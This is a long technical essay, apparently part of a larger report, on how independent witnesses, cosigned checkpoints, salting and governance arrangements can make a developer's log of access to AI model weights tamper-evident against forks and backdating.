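For a billion users, of whom a fifth are silent and 1% malicious, the paper calculates that 1,541 signatures are needed at a standard level of cryptographic security. If 20% are malicious, 20,537 are needed. At about two milliseconds per signature on an iPhone 12, checking would take roughly 3 seconds in the first case and 41 seconds in the second. The scheme assumes that fewer than a third of active users are corrupt and that a reliable directory gives each user exactly one registered key. In *Fortress*, Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026) object that someone has to vouch for those identities, which brings back the trusted third party that the scheme was meant to remove. The objection is fair, but an equally serious problem for a weight-access log is that a lottery only protects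 a large group, and six overseers are too few.

In *Fortress*, every user signs the view they receive from the server each round and asks the server to forward it to their contacts and their contacts' contacts. The server cannot forge these signatures, so a user who was shown a different history will either see the conflict or notice that messages are missing.

When someone loses a phone and needs a new key, the server could announce a false key in that person's name. To prevent this, contacts accept a new key only after a majority of the owner's other contacts have in effect confirmed it. The owner must also reach one contact outside the service, for instance by meeting to scan a code. Kucherenko and colleagues argue that any scheme needs at least one such exchange for each lost key.

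They prove that, within four rounds, either all users agree on the server's view or someone holds evidence of misbehaviour that anyone can verify. The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- everyone is always online, and the rounds are perfectly synchronised
- the network of contacts is connected and never changes
- everyone begins with the right keys
- an attacker compromises at most one user in any neighbourhood of contacts
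- nobody replaces a key twice within five rounds
- the attacker cannot intercept or impersonate contact outside the service

The authors say the protocol is not ready for deployment. Several of these assumptions are unrealistic for millions of strangers, but six overseers could come close to meeting most of them. They can exchange public keys at one meeting, and an overseer who replaces a laptop can phone the others.

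Two features of *Fortress* are worth copying. A missing message prompts contact outside the service, so the server gains little by blocking one. The server also signs only one view for each round, so two different signed views for the same round prove misconduct. A developer could likewise number its checkpoints and promise to sign only one for each number. Two different signed checkpoints with the same number would then prove a breach, even if their trees had different sizes, and the overseers would not need a consistency proof.

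Overseers who compare roots by telephone should read out all 64 hexadecimal characters of the 32-byte root. Comparing only the first 16 would be unsafe, because the operator writes both versions of the disputed entry and can vary a meaningless detail in each until the two roots begin with the same 16 characters. It could expect to find such a pair after a few billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can make.

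### A schedule for six overseers

For example, two independent directors, an auditing firm, a regulator, a public AI safety institute and the developer's insurer could serve as six overseers and divide the work among themselves.

1. At midnight the operator signs a numbered checkpoint, even if the log has not grown.
2. By noon each overseer's software fetches it, verifies that it continues the last one, signs it and posts it to a mailing list hosted outside the company. The auditing firm adds the last checkpoint that the key server accepted, which it reads from the key server directly.
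3. If a checkpoint is missing at noon, another overseer telephones the absent party within 24 hours and compares roots by voice.
4. If the root is still missing 24 hours after that, the others treat the absence as an alarm.

The six checkers can find a fork without comparing all fifteen possible pairs. A fork divides them into groups, and any comparison between members of different groups reveals it. If each checker compares with the next in a circle, any division separates at least two neighboring pairs, so they will find the fork even if one comparison doesn't happen. A mailing list where everyone sees every checkpoint is easier to run and works at least as well.

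The delay is longest when the operator forks the log just after midnight, because the next checkpoint that could reveal the fork is then a full interval away.

| How often they compare | Longest delay if all six checkpoints arrive | Longest delay if one never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Weekly | 7.5 days | 9.5 days |
| Monthly | 31.5 days | 33.5 days |
| Quarterly, at board meetings | 92.5 days | 94.5 days |

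Any time the operator is allowed for logging an access adds to these figures. Software can do the daily comparison at almost no cost, and people need to act only when something is missing or wrong. Comparing quarterly to fit a board's calendar would give a thief a head start of as much as three months. The directors' letters of appointment and the auditing firm's contract should permit sharing checkpoints, so that no one has to consult a lawyer first.

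The most likely failure is that the overseers stop comparing checkpoints, perhaps after someone changes jobs or a script breaks. This could go unnoticed, because the log keeps growing and the key server keeps decrypting. A developer that can read the mailing list may be the first to notice, and could fork the log the next day. The overseers can guard against this with a drill in which one of them deliberately withholds a checkpoint every few months to see whether anyone calls to ask about it.

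The operator may also end up carrying the messages without anyone planning it, because directors often use company email or a laptop that the company's IT staff administer. Signatures don't help if the developer controls the laptop that checks them, so the directors need machines that the developer does not manage.

Even a daily exchange that works perfectly finds a fork only after the operator has used it. A key server that receives a checkpoint at 02:14 has no way to check whether any overseer has compared it, and the weights may have been taken by noon. A developer might therefore use witnesses, an organised form of gossip in which checkpoints are compared before they are used and the key server rejects any checkpoint without enough cosignatures.

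## Getting a private log's checkpoints cosigned

If a key server rejects checkpoints that lack cosignatures, the operator has to collect those signatures before submitting a checkpoint. In the 02:14 example, the operator can't use tree A at the key server until outsiders have signed it, and an outsider who has signed tree A will refuse to sign tree B.

### From thousands of witnesses to a handful

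Syta and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 2015 and called their protocol CoSi, short for collective signing. Someone who controls a victim's network connection can block gossip, but the victim can still count the signatures that arrive with a checkpoint. The group of witnesses can't be open to anyone, because an attacker could enrol enough fake witnesses to reach any threshold.

CoSi was designed for thousands of witnesses. It arranges them in a tree with the operator at the top and merges their signatures on the way up. Each witness i has a secret key xᵢ and a public key Xᵢ = G^xᵢ, where G is a fixed public value and nobody knows a feasible way to work back from Xᵢ to xᵢ. A signing round has four phases:

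1. The operator announces the round down the tree, with or without the statement S that it wants signed.
2. Each witness picks a random secret vᵢ, computes G^vᵢ, multiplies it by the values from the witnesses below and passes the product up. The operator ends up with V, the product for the whole group.
3. The operator computes c = H(V, S) and sends c down the tree, along with S if the witnesses don't have it yet.
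4. Each witness computes vᵢ − c·xᵢ, adds the sums from the witnesses below and passes the total up. The operator ends up with a grand total, r.

The pair (c, r) is the collective signature. A checker multiplies the public keys of the witnesses who took part to get X, then computes G^r · X^c. The secret keys cancel out and leave V, so hashing V with S must give c again. When nearly all the witnesses take part, the signature and the list of missing witnesses fit in under 100 bytes, whereas separate 64-byte signatures from 8,192 witnesses would take about 524 kilobytes.

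In tests with 8,192 witnesses and a simulated 200-millisecond round trip between any two, a signing round took slightly over two seconds on average and always less than three. The largest test had 33,825 witnesses, all running on 32 machines. Syta and colleagues attributed the slowdown above 8,192 witnesses mainly to overloaded machines. In their tests, collecting separate signatures was faster for small groups and became impractical only beyond about 256 witnesses.

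A weight-access log might have only six witnesses, so it doesn't need CoSi's signing tree. The tree would even be a drawback, because in the basic version of CoSi the operator has to restart the round if a witness drops out partway through. CoSi's rule that checkers accept nothing until the witnesses have signed is still worth keeping.

Meiklejohn and colleagues kept that rule in 2020 and dropped the tree. Their witnesses never communicate with one another:

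1. The operator sends a new checkpoint to every witness.
2. Each witness that is online verifies the operator's signature and replies with the newest checkpoint it holds.
3. The operator sends a consistency proof from that checkpoint to the new one.
4. If the proof passes, the witness stores the new checkpoint. If not, it can hand both checkpoints and the failed proof to an investigator.
5. A checker later asks the witnesses for their most recent checkpoints, which they sign and send. The checker accepts the newest one that enough of them hold.

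The researchers simulated three settings on one workstation, with a delay of 100 milliseconds on every message. Each threshold is high enough that any two groups of that size share an honest witness. The section "How many witnesses, and how many must sign" explains this condition. In the table, "spreading" covers steps 1 to 4 for one checkpoint and ends when enough witnesses have accepted it, while "collecting" covers step 5.

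| Setting | Witnesses (dishonest) | Minimum uptime | Threshold | Spreading | Collecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of log, few witnesses | 25 (6) | 90% | 16 | 3.06 s, 2.2 kB | 0.200 s, 65 kB |
| Logs of messaging keys | 97 (12) | 85% | 55 | 0.30 s, 0.15 kB | 0.202 s, 145 kB |
| Certificate Transparency | 25 (3) | 99% | 15 | 0.48 s, 0.25 kB | 0.200 s, 17 kB |

Network delay accounts for almost all of the time. Verifying a consistency proof took about 6 microseconds and signing took about 90. The three-second figure arose because too few honest witnesses were online at the first attempt and the operator had to repeat its request. The collected data is large mainly because a checker asks each witness for several recent checkpoints (16, 10 and 4 in the three settings) in case some witnesses missed the latest. Each checkpoint with its signature takes 176 bytes, so one from each of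 six witnesses would total about one kilobyte.

These figures rule out computing load as an objection to using witnesses. They are weak evidence of how reliable real witnesses would be, because uptime in the simulation was a setting, and a real regulator's server may be down for a whole weekend.

### What the operator sends and what the witness checks

A developer setting up witnesses today would probably use the protocol from the Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP), which also publishes the checkpoint format mentioned earlier. C2SP isn't a standards body. C2SP's *The Community Cryptography Specification Project* explains that each specification's maintainers decide its contents without seeking consensus and publish numbered versions. A contract with a witness should therefore name the version.

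In C2SP's *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the operator collects the cosignatures and attaches them to the checkpoint. A checker can then verify everything offline, which suits a key server that should have no internet connection. Before the first request, the witness needs the log's name and the operator's public key. For Tuesday's tree A, the operator would send something like this:

```
old 6
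(hash i)
(hash e)
(hash k)

weight-log-1
7
(root hash of tree A)

— weight-log-1 (operator's signature)
```

The first line gives the size of the last checkpoint that this witness signed. The consistency proof follows, then the new checkpoint. The witness makes these checks in order:

| | Check | Reply if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The witness knows a log of this name | 404 |
| 2 | A key that it trusts for this log signed the checkpoint | 403 |
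| 3 | The old size is no larger than the new size | 400 |
| 4 | The old size equals that of the last checkpoint it cosigned for this log, or zero if there is none | 409, with the correct size |
| 5 | The consistency proof is valid | 422 |
| 6 | If the two sizes are equal, so are the root hashes | 409 |

If every check passes, the witness records the new checkpoint and then returns its dated cosignature. It only needs to store the latest checkpoint for each log.

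### Trees A and B at the witness

Suppose the witness signed Monday's six-entry checkpoint and the operator now submits tree A, which records the export. All the checks pass, and the witness stores tree A's seven-entry root. The operator then tries to get tree B cosigned for the regulator.

| What the operator tries | Old size given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tree B's seven entries as a continuation of Monday's six, with the proof i, r, k | 6 | Fails check 4: the witness answers "7" |
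| The same checkpoint as a resubmission of the current one | 7 | Fails check 6: the roots differ |
| The same checkpoint as the start of a new log | 0 | Fails check 4 |
| On Wednesday, tree B's eight entries | 7 | Fails check 5: no proof leads from tree A's root to tree B's |

The proof in the first attempt is valid, since tree B does continue Monday's log. The witness refuses it only because it has a record of already signing a seven-entry checkpoint. A regulator with no such record accepted the same proof earlier.

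The witness cannot determine which tree is true. If the operator submits tree B first, the witness will sign it and refuse tree A. But if the key server requires this witness's cosignature, tree A then cannot be used to decrypt the weights. With several witnesses, the operator could show tree A to some and tree B to others, so the cosignature threshold has to be high enough that the two trees can't both reach it.

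A 409 reply often has a harmless cause. If the witness stores a checkpoint but its reply gets lost, the operator's next request will give an outdated size, and the 409 reply lets the operator correct it. But the first attempt in the table already contains proof of a fork, because its signed seven-entry checkpoint has a different root from the one in the witness's records. The protocol doesn't require the witness to compare the two roots when it sends a 409, and it permits but doesn't require the witness to keep a failed request. A contract for a weight-access log should require both, and the witness should keep the operator's signature on every checkpoint it accepts. Otherwise the witness could discard proof of a fork.

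Witnesses accept requests from anyone who holds a checkpoint with the operator's valid signature, so an overseer such as the regulator can test for a fork without the operator's help. The regulator submits its seven-entry checkpoint with "old 7" and no proof. If the witness's latest checkpoint also has seven entries, the witness returns a cosignature when the roots match and a 409 when they don't. The regulator should run the test promptly, because it no longer works once the witness's latest checkpoint has eight entries.

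### Why checking and storing must be one step

Suppose the operator sends trees A and B to the witness at the same time. If the witness's software checks both requests before it stores either, it compares each tree with Monday's six entries. Both trees pass, so the witness signs both sides of a fork.

The specification describes a related accident. Two requests arrive together, one for N entries and one for N + K, and both pass the witness's checks. The witness stores and signs the larger checkpoint, then stores and signs the smaller one. Its record has now gone back by K entries, so the operator could replace those entries with others and get the new version cosigned too. The specification therefore requires the witness to compare the old size and store the new checkpoint as one indivisible operation.

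The witness must also save the checkpoint before it replies. If it signed tree A and crashed before saving, it would restart with Monday's checkpoint and could then sign tree B too.

Ordinary IT maintenance can cause the same failure. A witness restored from a week-old backup after a disk failure has no record of the cosignatures it made that week. Two servers that share a signing key but have separate databases can each sign a different tree. A new witness has signed nothing yet, so it will accept any tree as its first. Before a new or restored witness starts signing, its staff should get the latest cosigned checkpoint from the other witnesses or the overseers and load it by hand.

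### What a dated cosignature asserts

Niels Möller, writing on the mailing list of the logging project Sigsum, breaks a single cosignature down into three claims by the witness:

- it has seen this tree, published under this log's key
- at the stated time, this was the most recent tree it had seen from the log
- the tree includes every entry in any tree that it has ever cosigned for this log

He thinks it is confusing to read a cosignature as a claim that the log is append-only, since the witness can vouch only for trees it has signed. His third claim, which matters most to an auditing firm that reads the entries, is that if the firm reads everything under one cosigned root, the operator can't have had that witness cosign an earlier entry the firm hasn't seen.

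C2SP's tlog cosignature specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, defines two kinds of signature. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, takes 72 bytes including the date. ML-DSA-44 takes 2,428 bytes and is secure against quantum computers, and the specification recommends it for new systems. Size is no reason to choose the older Ed25519, because six ML-DSA-44 cosignatures on a checkpoint every ten minutes would add up to about 2.1 megabytes a day.

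A checkpoint can have extra lines below the root hash, and a developer might put a checkpoint number there. Witnesses don't vouch for those lines, and ML-DSA-44 cosignatures don't cover them, so overseers who want numbered checkpoints, as suggested for the six-member mailing list, will have to check the numbers themselves.

A witness can also attach a further promise to its key. One of the specification's examples is a promise that the witness has copied the whole log up to the checkpoint's size. An auditing firm that stores the entries could make that promise, while a regulator that receives only hashes would sign the basic statement. Checkers have to learn separately which promise goes with which key.

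The date is the main defence against a stale view. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) considered having the operator date the checkpoint and witnesses roughly verify the date. In the C2SP format, each witness supplies its own date, so the operator can't choose it. When the log hasn't grown, the operator resubmits the same checkpoint to get a fresh date.

A regulator's software should count only recent cosignatures towards the threshold. With ten minutes between cosigning rounds, a limit of 25 minutes leaves room for one failed round. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a working log of encryption keys that uses these tools. His first version didn't check that monitors were seeing recent checkpoints, and he later noted that checking the dates on cosignatures would take about 15 more lines of code.

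According to the C2SP protocol, monitors may need more cosignatures than other checkers do to rule out a stale view, and how they should get them is still under discussion. For a private log, the parties can solve this by agreeing that each witness will post its latest cosigned checkpoint to the overseers' mailing list, so that the operator is no longer the only source of cosigned checkpoints.

### What a private log needs besides

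A witness that follows the C2SP protocol answers requests, but it has no duty to notice if the operator submits nothing for a month. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Steven Mih, 2026), the draft mentioned earlier, sets out rules that close this gap. It is one person's submission to the IETF, which has not endorsed it. The draft leaves publication of checkpoints optional but imposes several obligations once an operator chooses to publish them.

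The operator must set a maximum interval between checkpoints and tell every witness. If each witness sets an alarm for a missing checkpoint, somebody can then act on it.

The operator must also name the witnesses it relies on, and a witness it runs itself, which Mih calls a replica, doesn't count. Changes to the list of witness keys inside the key server should need approval from someone outside the company. Otherwise, the developer's staff could replace the outside witnesses with their own.

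Some outside services will timestamp or register a checkpoint without checking that it continues the previous one. According to the draft, such a service establishes only that the checkpoint existed at a certain time. It would accept both tree A and tree B. When a developer announces that a third party registers its checkpoints, the first question is whether that party compares each checkpoint with the last one it accepted.

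The operator's last obligation is not to overstate what witnessing protects. Entries added since the last witnessed checkpoint are no better protected than those in an unwitnessed log. If the operator claims that "only thirty people have read these weights since March", it should add "up to the checkpoint that our witnesses signed at midnight".

One of Mih's rules is too strict to copy as written. Each of his checkpoints names its predecessor, and a witness must refuse a checkpoint unless that predecessor is the last one it accepted. The witness must also treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering, never as an error to retry. Read literally, the rule requires a witness that was offline for one round to reject the next checkpoint unless the operator first sends the one it missed. Under the C2SP protocol, the operator instead builds a proof from the log size the witness last signed. A developer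 would do better to combine the C2SP procedure with Mih's rules on intervals, named witnesses and claims.

### How long an entry can go unwitnessed

Until a witness has signed a checkpoint that covers an entry, the operator can change, remove or backdate the entry without contradicting anyone's records. Mih puts the window for backdating at the declared interval plus the time the witness takes. The table assumes 55,000 accesses a day and ten seconds to collect cosignatures, which is about three times the slowest average in the simulation by Meiklejohn and colleagues.

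| | Ten-minute interval | One-day interval |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time unwitnessed | 10 min 10 s | 24 h 10 s |
| The same, if one round fails | 20 min 10 s | 48 h 10 s |
| Average number of entries per checkpoint | 382 | 55,000 |
| Checkpoints in a year | 52,560 | 365 |

Any delay in logging the access adds to the time before witnesses cover it. If the log issues a checkpoint every ten minutes, starting on the hour, witnesses cover the 02:14 export by 02:20:10. If the only checkpoint is at midnight, the export stays unwitnessed for 21 hours and 46 minutes, which gives management a full working day to decide what the entry should say. If management replaces the export with a routine read before midnight, it doesn't need to fork the log, because witnesses receive a checkpoint only for the false tree.

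A day between checkpoints is therefore too long for model weights, and shortening the interval to ten minutes adds very little overhead. A witness could store a year of ten-minute checkpoints, at 112 bytes each, in about 5.9 megabytes. Valsorda's log can issue checkpoints as often as every second when it is busy, and it issues one a day when nothing happens.

The checkpoint interval also determines how long people wait if the key server requires a cosigned entry before decrypting. With checkpoints every ten minutes, the average wait would be about five minutes, which is unacceptable for 55,000 routine reads a day. The key server could let known jobs on approved machines read the weights immediately and have witnesses cosign a checkpoint covering those entries afterwards. It would hold exports, and any requests from unfamiliar machines, until it had a cosigned checkpoint and an inclusion proof.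 A ten-minute wait is acceptable for an employee with a legitimate reason to export weights.

The drawback is that exports stop if too few witnesses are online. Developers will want an emergency override, but an attacker would look for it first, so using it should require approval from outside the company.

### What the witnesses learn

A witness sees the log's name, its size, the time of each request and some hashes. According to Mih's draft, a checkpoint reveals only the log's size and the interval between checkpoints. That is nearly right, but size and timing can be informative, and some of the hashes may reveal more than they appear to.

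In the request for tree A, the hash e covers only entry 6. The structure in Mih's draft can expose a single entry's hash even without a proof. *COSE Receipts for MMRs* (Bryce, 2026) specifies this structure as a row of complete trees whose top hashes together form the commitment. With seven entries, the trees hold four, two and one, so the commitment includes the newest entry's own hash. This happens whenever the number of entries is odd.

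A witness can test guesses against such a hash. Suppose an entry gives the time to the second within a known ten-minute interval, and the company has 300 accounts, 1,000 machines, 50 weight files, 4 kinds of action and 20 approvers. There are then 600 × 300 × 1,000 × 50 × 4 × 20 = 720 billion possible entries. A single graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in 12 minutes. The attacker would have to know the company's account and machine names, but a rival that has hired a former employee might know them.

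The remedy is to add a secret random salt to each entry before hashing it. A 16-byte salt multiplies the number of guesses by 2¹²⁸, which makes the search infeasible. Each entry needs its own salt, because anyone given a shared salt to verify one entry could use it to start guessing the others. All salts should also have the same length, so that nobody can later move bytes from the salt into the entry and claim that the same hash represents a different entry.

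Key directories have a similar problem. Valsorda points out that hashing users' email addresses would still let an attacker guess them offline. His log instead stores the output of a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. This lets people search the log for a particular address. The IETF's draft protocol for key transparency stores a commitment to each value instead of the value. Outsiders don't need to search a weight-access log, so salts are enough.

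The operator must save the salt and the full text before adding the entry to the log. Valsorda explains, about his own log, that a lost original looks exactly like one the operator refuses to hand over.

Witnesses can see how busy the log is even when its entries are salted. If it usually grows by 380 entries in ten minutes and one night grows by 5,000, every witness can tell that something unusual has happened, perhaps the launch of a new model. A checkpoint issued specially for an export would also reveal the minute the export took place. Submitting checkpoints at fixed intervals solves this timing problem, because the operator submits one at 02:20 whether or not anyone has touched the weights.

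The dummy entries suggested earlier hide the number of accesses if the operator adds enough to give every interval the same total. Mih's draft allows such padding but doesn't define a method. A total of 1,024 entries per ten minutes would leave room for nearly three times the average traffic. The log would gain about 54 million entries a year instead of 20 million, and the longest inclusion proof would grow from 25 hashes to 26. If an interval had more than 1,024 real entries, the operator would pad to the next multiple of 1,024, and witnesses would learn only roughly how many there were.

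Choosing a power of two also keeps witnesses from receiving the hash of any single entry. If every checkpoint's size is a multiple of 1,024, each hash in a consistency proof covers at least 1,024 entries. Salts are still necessary because inclusion proofs contain hashes of single entries. For example, a regulator who verifies entry 3 receives the hash of entry 2.

A witness must not be able to tell dummy entries from real ones, but the auditing firm needs the text and salt of every dummy. If the firm skipped the dummies, the operator could hide the 02:14 export by logging it as one.

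## Board members and auditors as witnesses

Whether a director, an accounting firm or a university runs the witness software, it will not cosign tree B. But witnesses differ in how easily the operator could get them to switch the software off, lend out the key or keep quiet afterwards. Anyone choosing witnesses for a weight-access log can ask five questions about each candidate.

| Test | What to ask |
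|---|---|
| Independence | Can the developer dismiss the witness, cut its income or offer it a job? |
| Control of the key | Could anyone who works for the developer, including IT staff, make the key sign? |
| Uptime | Will the witness answer at 02:20 on a Sunday? |
| Motive | What does the witness lose by signing both trees, or by refusing one and telling nobody? |
| Legal freedom | Has the developer agreed in writing that the witness may show any checkpoint or failed request to the other overseers? |

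The witness has to be a server that runs day and night. A log with ten-minute checkpoints issues 1,008 of them a week, and a director who ran the witness on a laptop that is open for eight hours each weekday would miss 768. A director who can't look after a server needs somebody outside the developer to do it. That person then controls the key in practice, so the five tests apply to them too.

The written agreement must be in place before anything goes wrong. Otherwise, a witness that has just refused to cosign tree B may wait for legal advice before telling anyone.

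### What the work involves

A witness needs no expertise in AI or cryptography, because the software makes every check. Unlike most outsiders who examine AI developers, it also needs no access to the log's entries, the weights or the company's network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts to list seven security risks of letting outside evaluators in, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the engagement. It describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access because of these risks and evaluators then lack the information they need. A witness avoids this problem because it receives only a log's name, its size and some hashes.

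The people who run the witness keep its server running, guard its key and respond when the software refuses a checkpoint. Refusing takes no courage, because the software does it unless someone interferes. To help a dishonest operator, someone would have to reset the witness's stored checkpoint or sign tree B by hand. Either act would leave two cosignatures from the same key on seven-entry checkpoints with different roots. Anyone who later obtained both could show that the witness had broken its one rule, unless the people running it could prove that a thief had its key or that a restored backup was to blame.

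Guarding the signing key is the part of a witness's job that needs an engineer. Many organisations keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs with the key on request but never releases it, so a thief can't copy it. But an ordinary module signs whatever its server sends, so an intruder who takes over the server can still get a cosignature on tree B. The stored checkpoint and the consistency check therefore need the same protection as the key, ideally inside the same device.

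### Directors and trustees

Directors have a legal reason to care about the log. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have held since the *Caremark* case of 1996 that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a fatal listeria outbreak, because the shareholder alleged that the board had no such system for food safety. An AI developer's board would struggle to argue that the theft of its weights was a less central risk to its business than unsafe food was to Blue Bell's. Delaware law also lets each director inspect the company's records for purposes related to the role, so a director can request checkpoints under that right.

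Some directors are much more independent than others. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) uses the company's certificate of incorporation to describe the board's seven seats before the planned share offering: two elected by common shareholders, one by preferred shareholders and four by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that holds a special share in the company. One of the Trust's four seats was vacant. The two directors elected by common shareholders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. They run the operator, so they can't be witnesses to its log.

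Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), the Trust keeps its power to elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders get 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. A director elected by the Trust would therefore be a more independent witness than one the founders can vote out.

The trustees look like even better witnesses. The registration statement describes them as financially disinterested, and they elect their own successors for one-year terms. They also have a use for the log because, according to loops, Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. In October 2026, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, named four trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who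 runs a security think tank; former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and Stubbs. They could be responsible for a witness without understanding hash trees.

The Trust's fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left it in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. If he had held a witness key as a trustee, an Anthropic executive would have held one the day he changed jobs. A trustee or director who begins talking to the developer about employment should give up the key at once, and the other witnesses should know when that happens.

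The Trust may also be less secure than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Doing so over one awkward log entry would be drastic, but a trustee may still avoid a dispute they expect to lose.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints and can remove the operating company's directors under the October 2025 restructuring. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's, so he is better placed than most to be a witness. Nearly everyone else on the Foundation's board at the restructuring also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman.

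OpenAI is also the best-known example of directors losing their seats after confronting management. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. Pressure decided the outcome, rather than the formal power to remove directors. A director who reported a forked log could expect similar pressure from employees whose shares depend on the company's reputation.

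Directors also have more ordinary weaknesses as witnesses. They use company devices, have confidentiality duties, and rely on company staff to explain what an alarm means.

Directors also share a legal interest. They owe duties to the same company, and after a theft of weights they probably hear from the same lawyers and may be defendants in the same lawsuit, so they all have reason to say as little as possible. Five witnesses run by five directors therefore add little to the protection that one would give. The section "How many witnesses, and how many must sign" discusses this problem.

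### The outsiders who hold keys for the internet's root

Individuals have done a similar job since 2010 for the Domain Name System, which turns website names into network addresses. One signing key at the top of the system lets computers check that answers are genuine. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, keeps copies of that key in hardware modules at one site in California and one in Virginia.

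Under the normal procedure, ICANN's staff cannot use the key on their own. Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the internet community who work for neither ICANN nor Verisign, the company that maintains the root's records. Each officer has a metal key to a safe deposit box at the site, which holds a smart card for activating the module. The officers meet about four times a year for a ceremony, which at least three of the seven must attend. Staff follow a published script on camera, and anyone can watch online.

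These officers meet several of the criteria that directors fail. ICANN does not employ them, they live in different countries, and they agreed to a public role in which they attend the ceremony and object if something looks wrong. But the smart cards stay in ICANN's building, and ICANN could have the boxes drilled open, so the ceremony makes misuse of the key conspicuous but can't prevent it.

In April 2020 the pandemic kept officers from travelling, so several of them sent their metal keys to ICANN's staff in tamper-evident bags and followed the ceremony by video. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, to avoid another such ceremony soon. The response was sensible and ICANN carried it out openly, but it gave the outsiders' keys to the organisation they were there to check. The rules for a weight-access log should name in advance another outsider who will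 take over a witness's key in an emergency, so that nobody has to send it to the developer.

Quarterly ceremonies are far too infrequent for cosigning checkpoints every ten minutes, but they suit decisions that come up a few times a year, such as replacing a witness's key inside the key server or loading the latest checkpoint into a restored witness. Trustees and independent directors could join a group of seven, including people from outside the company, to approve these decisions. Each approval would require any three members and be recorded on video. This would use the trustees' and directors' judgment and standing, while servers handled the routine cosigning.

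### Auditing firms

An auditing firm can run a server around the clock, has its own lawyers and expects to sign statements that others rely on. It also risks losing more than one client's fee. If the firm cosigned both trees, the two cosignatures would be evidence in a negligence claim and would give every other client a reason to leave. A firm may have thousands of clients who pay mainly for its reputation, whereas a director sits on only a few boards.

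The audit firm will want its contract to say that a cosignature confirms only that the checkpoint continues the last one the firm signed, and is not an opinion on whether the entries are true or the weights are safe. Without that limit, the firm's insurer might object, and the developer could present a stream of automatic signatures as a clean audit.

The obvious objection is that the developer pays the firm and, as both sides know, can hire another next year if it dislikes the firm's questions. US law partly addresses this problem for company accounts. Since 2002 a listed company's audit committee, rather than its management, has had to hire the accountants, and the company must announce any change of accountants within four business days. A developer could copy both rules by having its trustees or independent directors appoint the witness and promising to tell every overseer when a witness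 leaves and why. Paying several years' fees in advance would also help.

The firm that audits the developer's accounts may have to decline to act as a witness. Independence rules restrict auditors from operating a client's internal controls, and a cosignature that the key server needs before it decrypts weights resembles such a control. Using a different firm as the witness avoids this problem.

An evaluator can depend on a developer for more than fees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. One of the evaluators it names is Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. The partnership is probably a small part of Accenture's income, so the firm may well pass Anthropic's test. The other overseers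 should still see how much of Accenture's income comes from the partnership, because Anthropic both wrote the test and chose the firm.

DigiNotar, the certificate authority whose failure led to Certificate Transparency, shows how little a periodic audit can guarantee. Outside auditors had certified the company against the European standard for certificate authorities. When the security firm Fox-IT investigated in 2011, it found that all the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator login, with a weak password, gave access to all of them. The public web servers ran outdated software, the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection, and there was no secure central log. The investigators never established a complete list of the fraudulent certificates.

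DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July, hired an outside security firm and revoked the false certificates it could find, but told neither the public nor the browser makers. The break-in became public at the end of August, after a user in Iran reported a warning in his browser. Outsiders had certified the company and the security firm knew about the break-in, but neither warned the people at risk. A witness would have checked more thoroughly, because it tests every checkpoint rather than a sample of procedures once a year. But it would have been no better at warning people unless its contract allowed it to speak up.

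### Cloudflare's checks on WhatsApp's key directory

WhatsApp already has an outside firm sign a log that WhatsApp runs. The log is a directory of users' encryption keys, and a false entry could let an eavesdropper pose as somebody's friend. Since September 2024, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has checked and signed each new version. Cloudflare calls this auditing, though the work is mostly that of a witness. Meunier and Galicer explain in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* that Cloudflare sees only hashes, never phone numbers or keys.

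WhatsApp gathers its updates into numbered versions called epochs and publishes a new one about every 30 seconds, twenty times as often as a log with ten-minute checkpoints. Cloudflare handles each epoch in two stages:

1. It checks that the epoch's number follows the last one and that neither the number nor the root hash has appeared before. It then signs the number, the root hash and the time it received them.
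2. Later, on separate machines, it fetches the proof that the new tree only adds to the old one. If the proof passes, it marks the epoch as verified.

The first stage stops the simplest split view, because WhatsApp can't get two different roots signed under the same epoch number. But a signature at that stage doesn't show that the new tree continues the old one. Suppose an AI developer used the same service and submitted tree A as epoch 7 and tree B as epoch 8. Tree B's number and root would both be new, so Cloudflare would sign tree B too under the rules in its technical documentation, *Key Transparency Auditor*. Tree B would fail only at the later proof check, and a key server that checked only the signature could release the weights before then.

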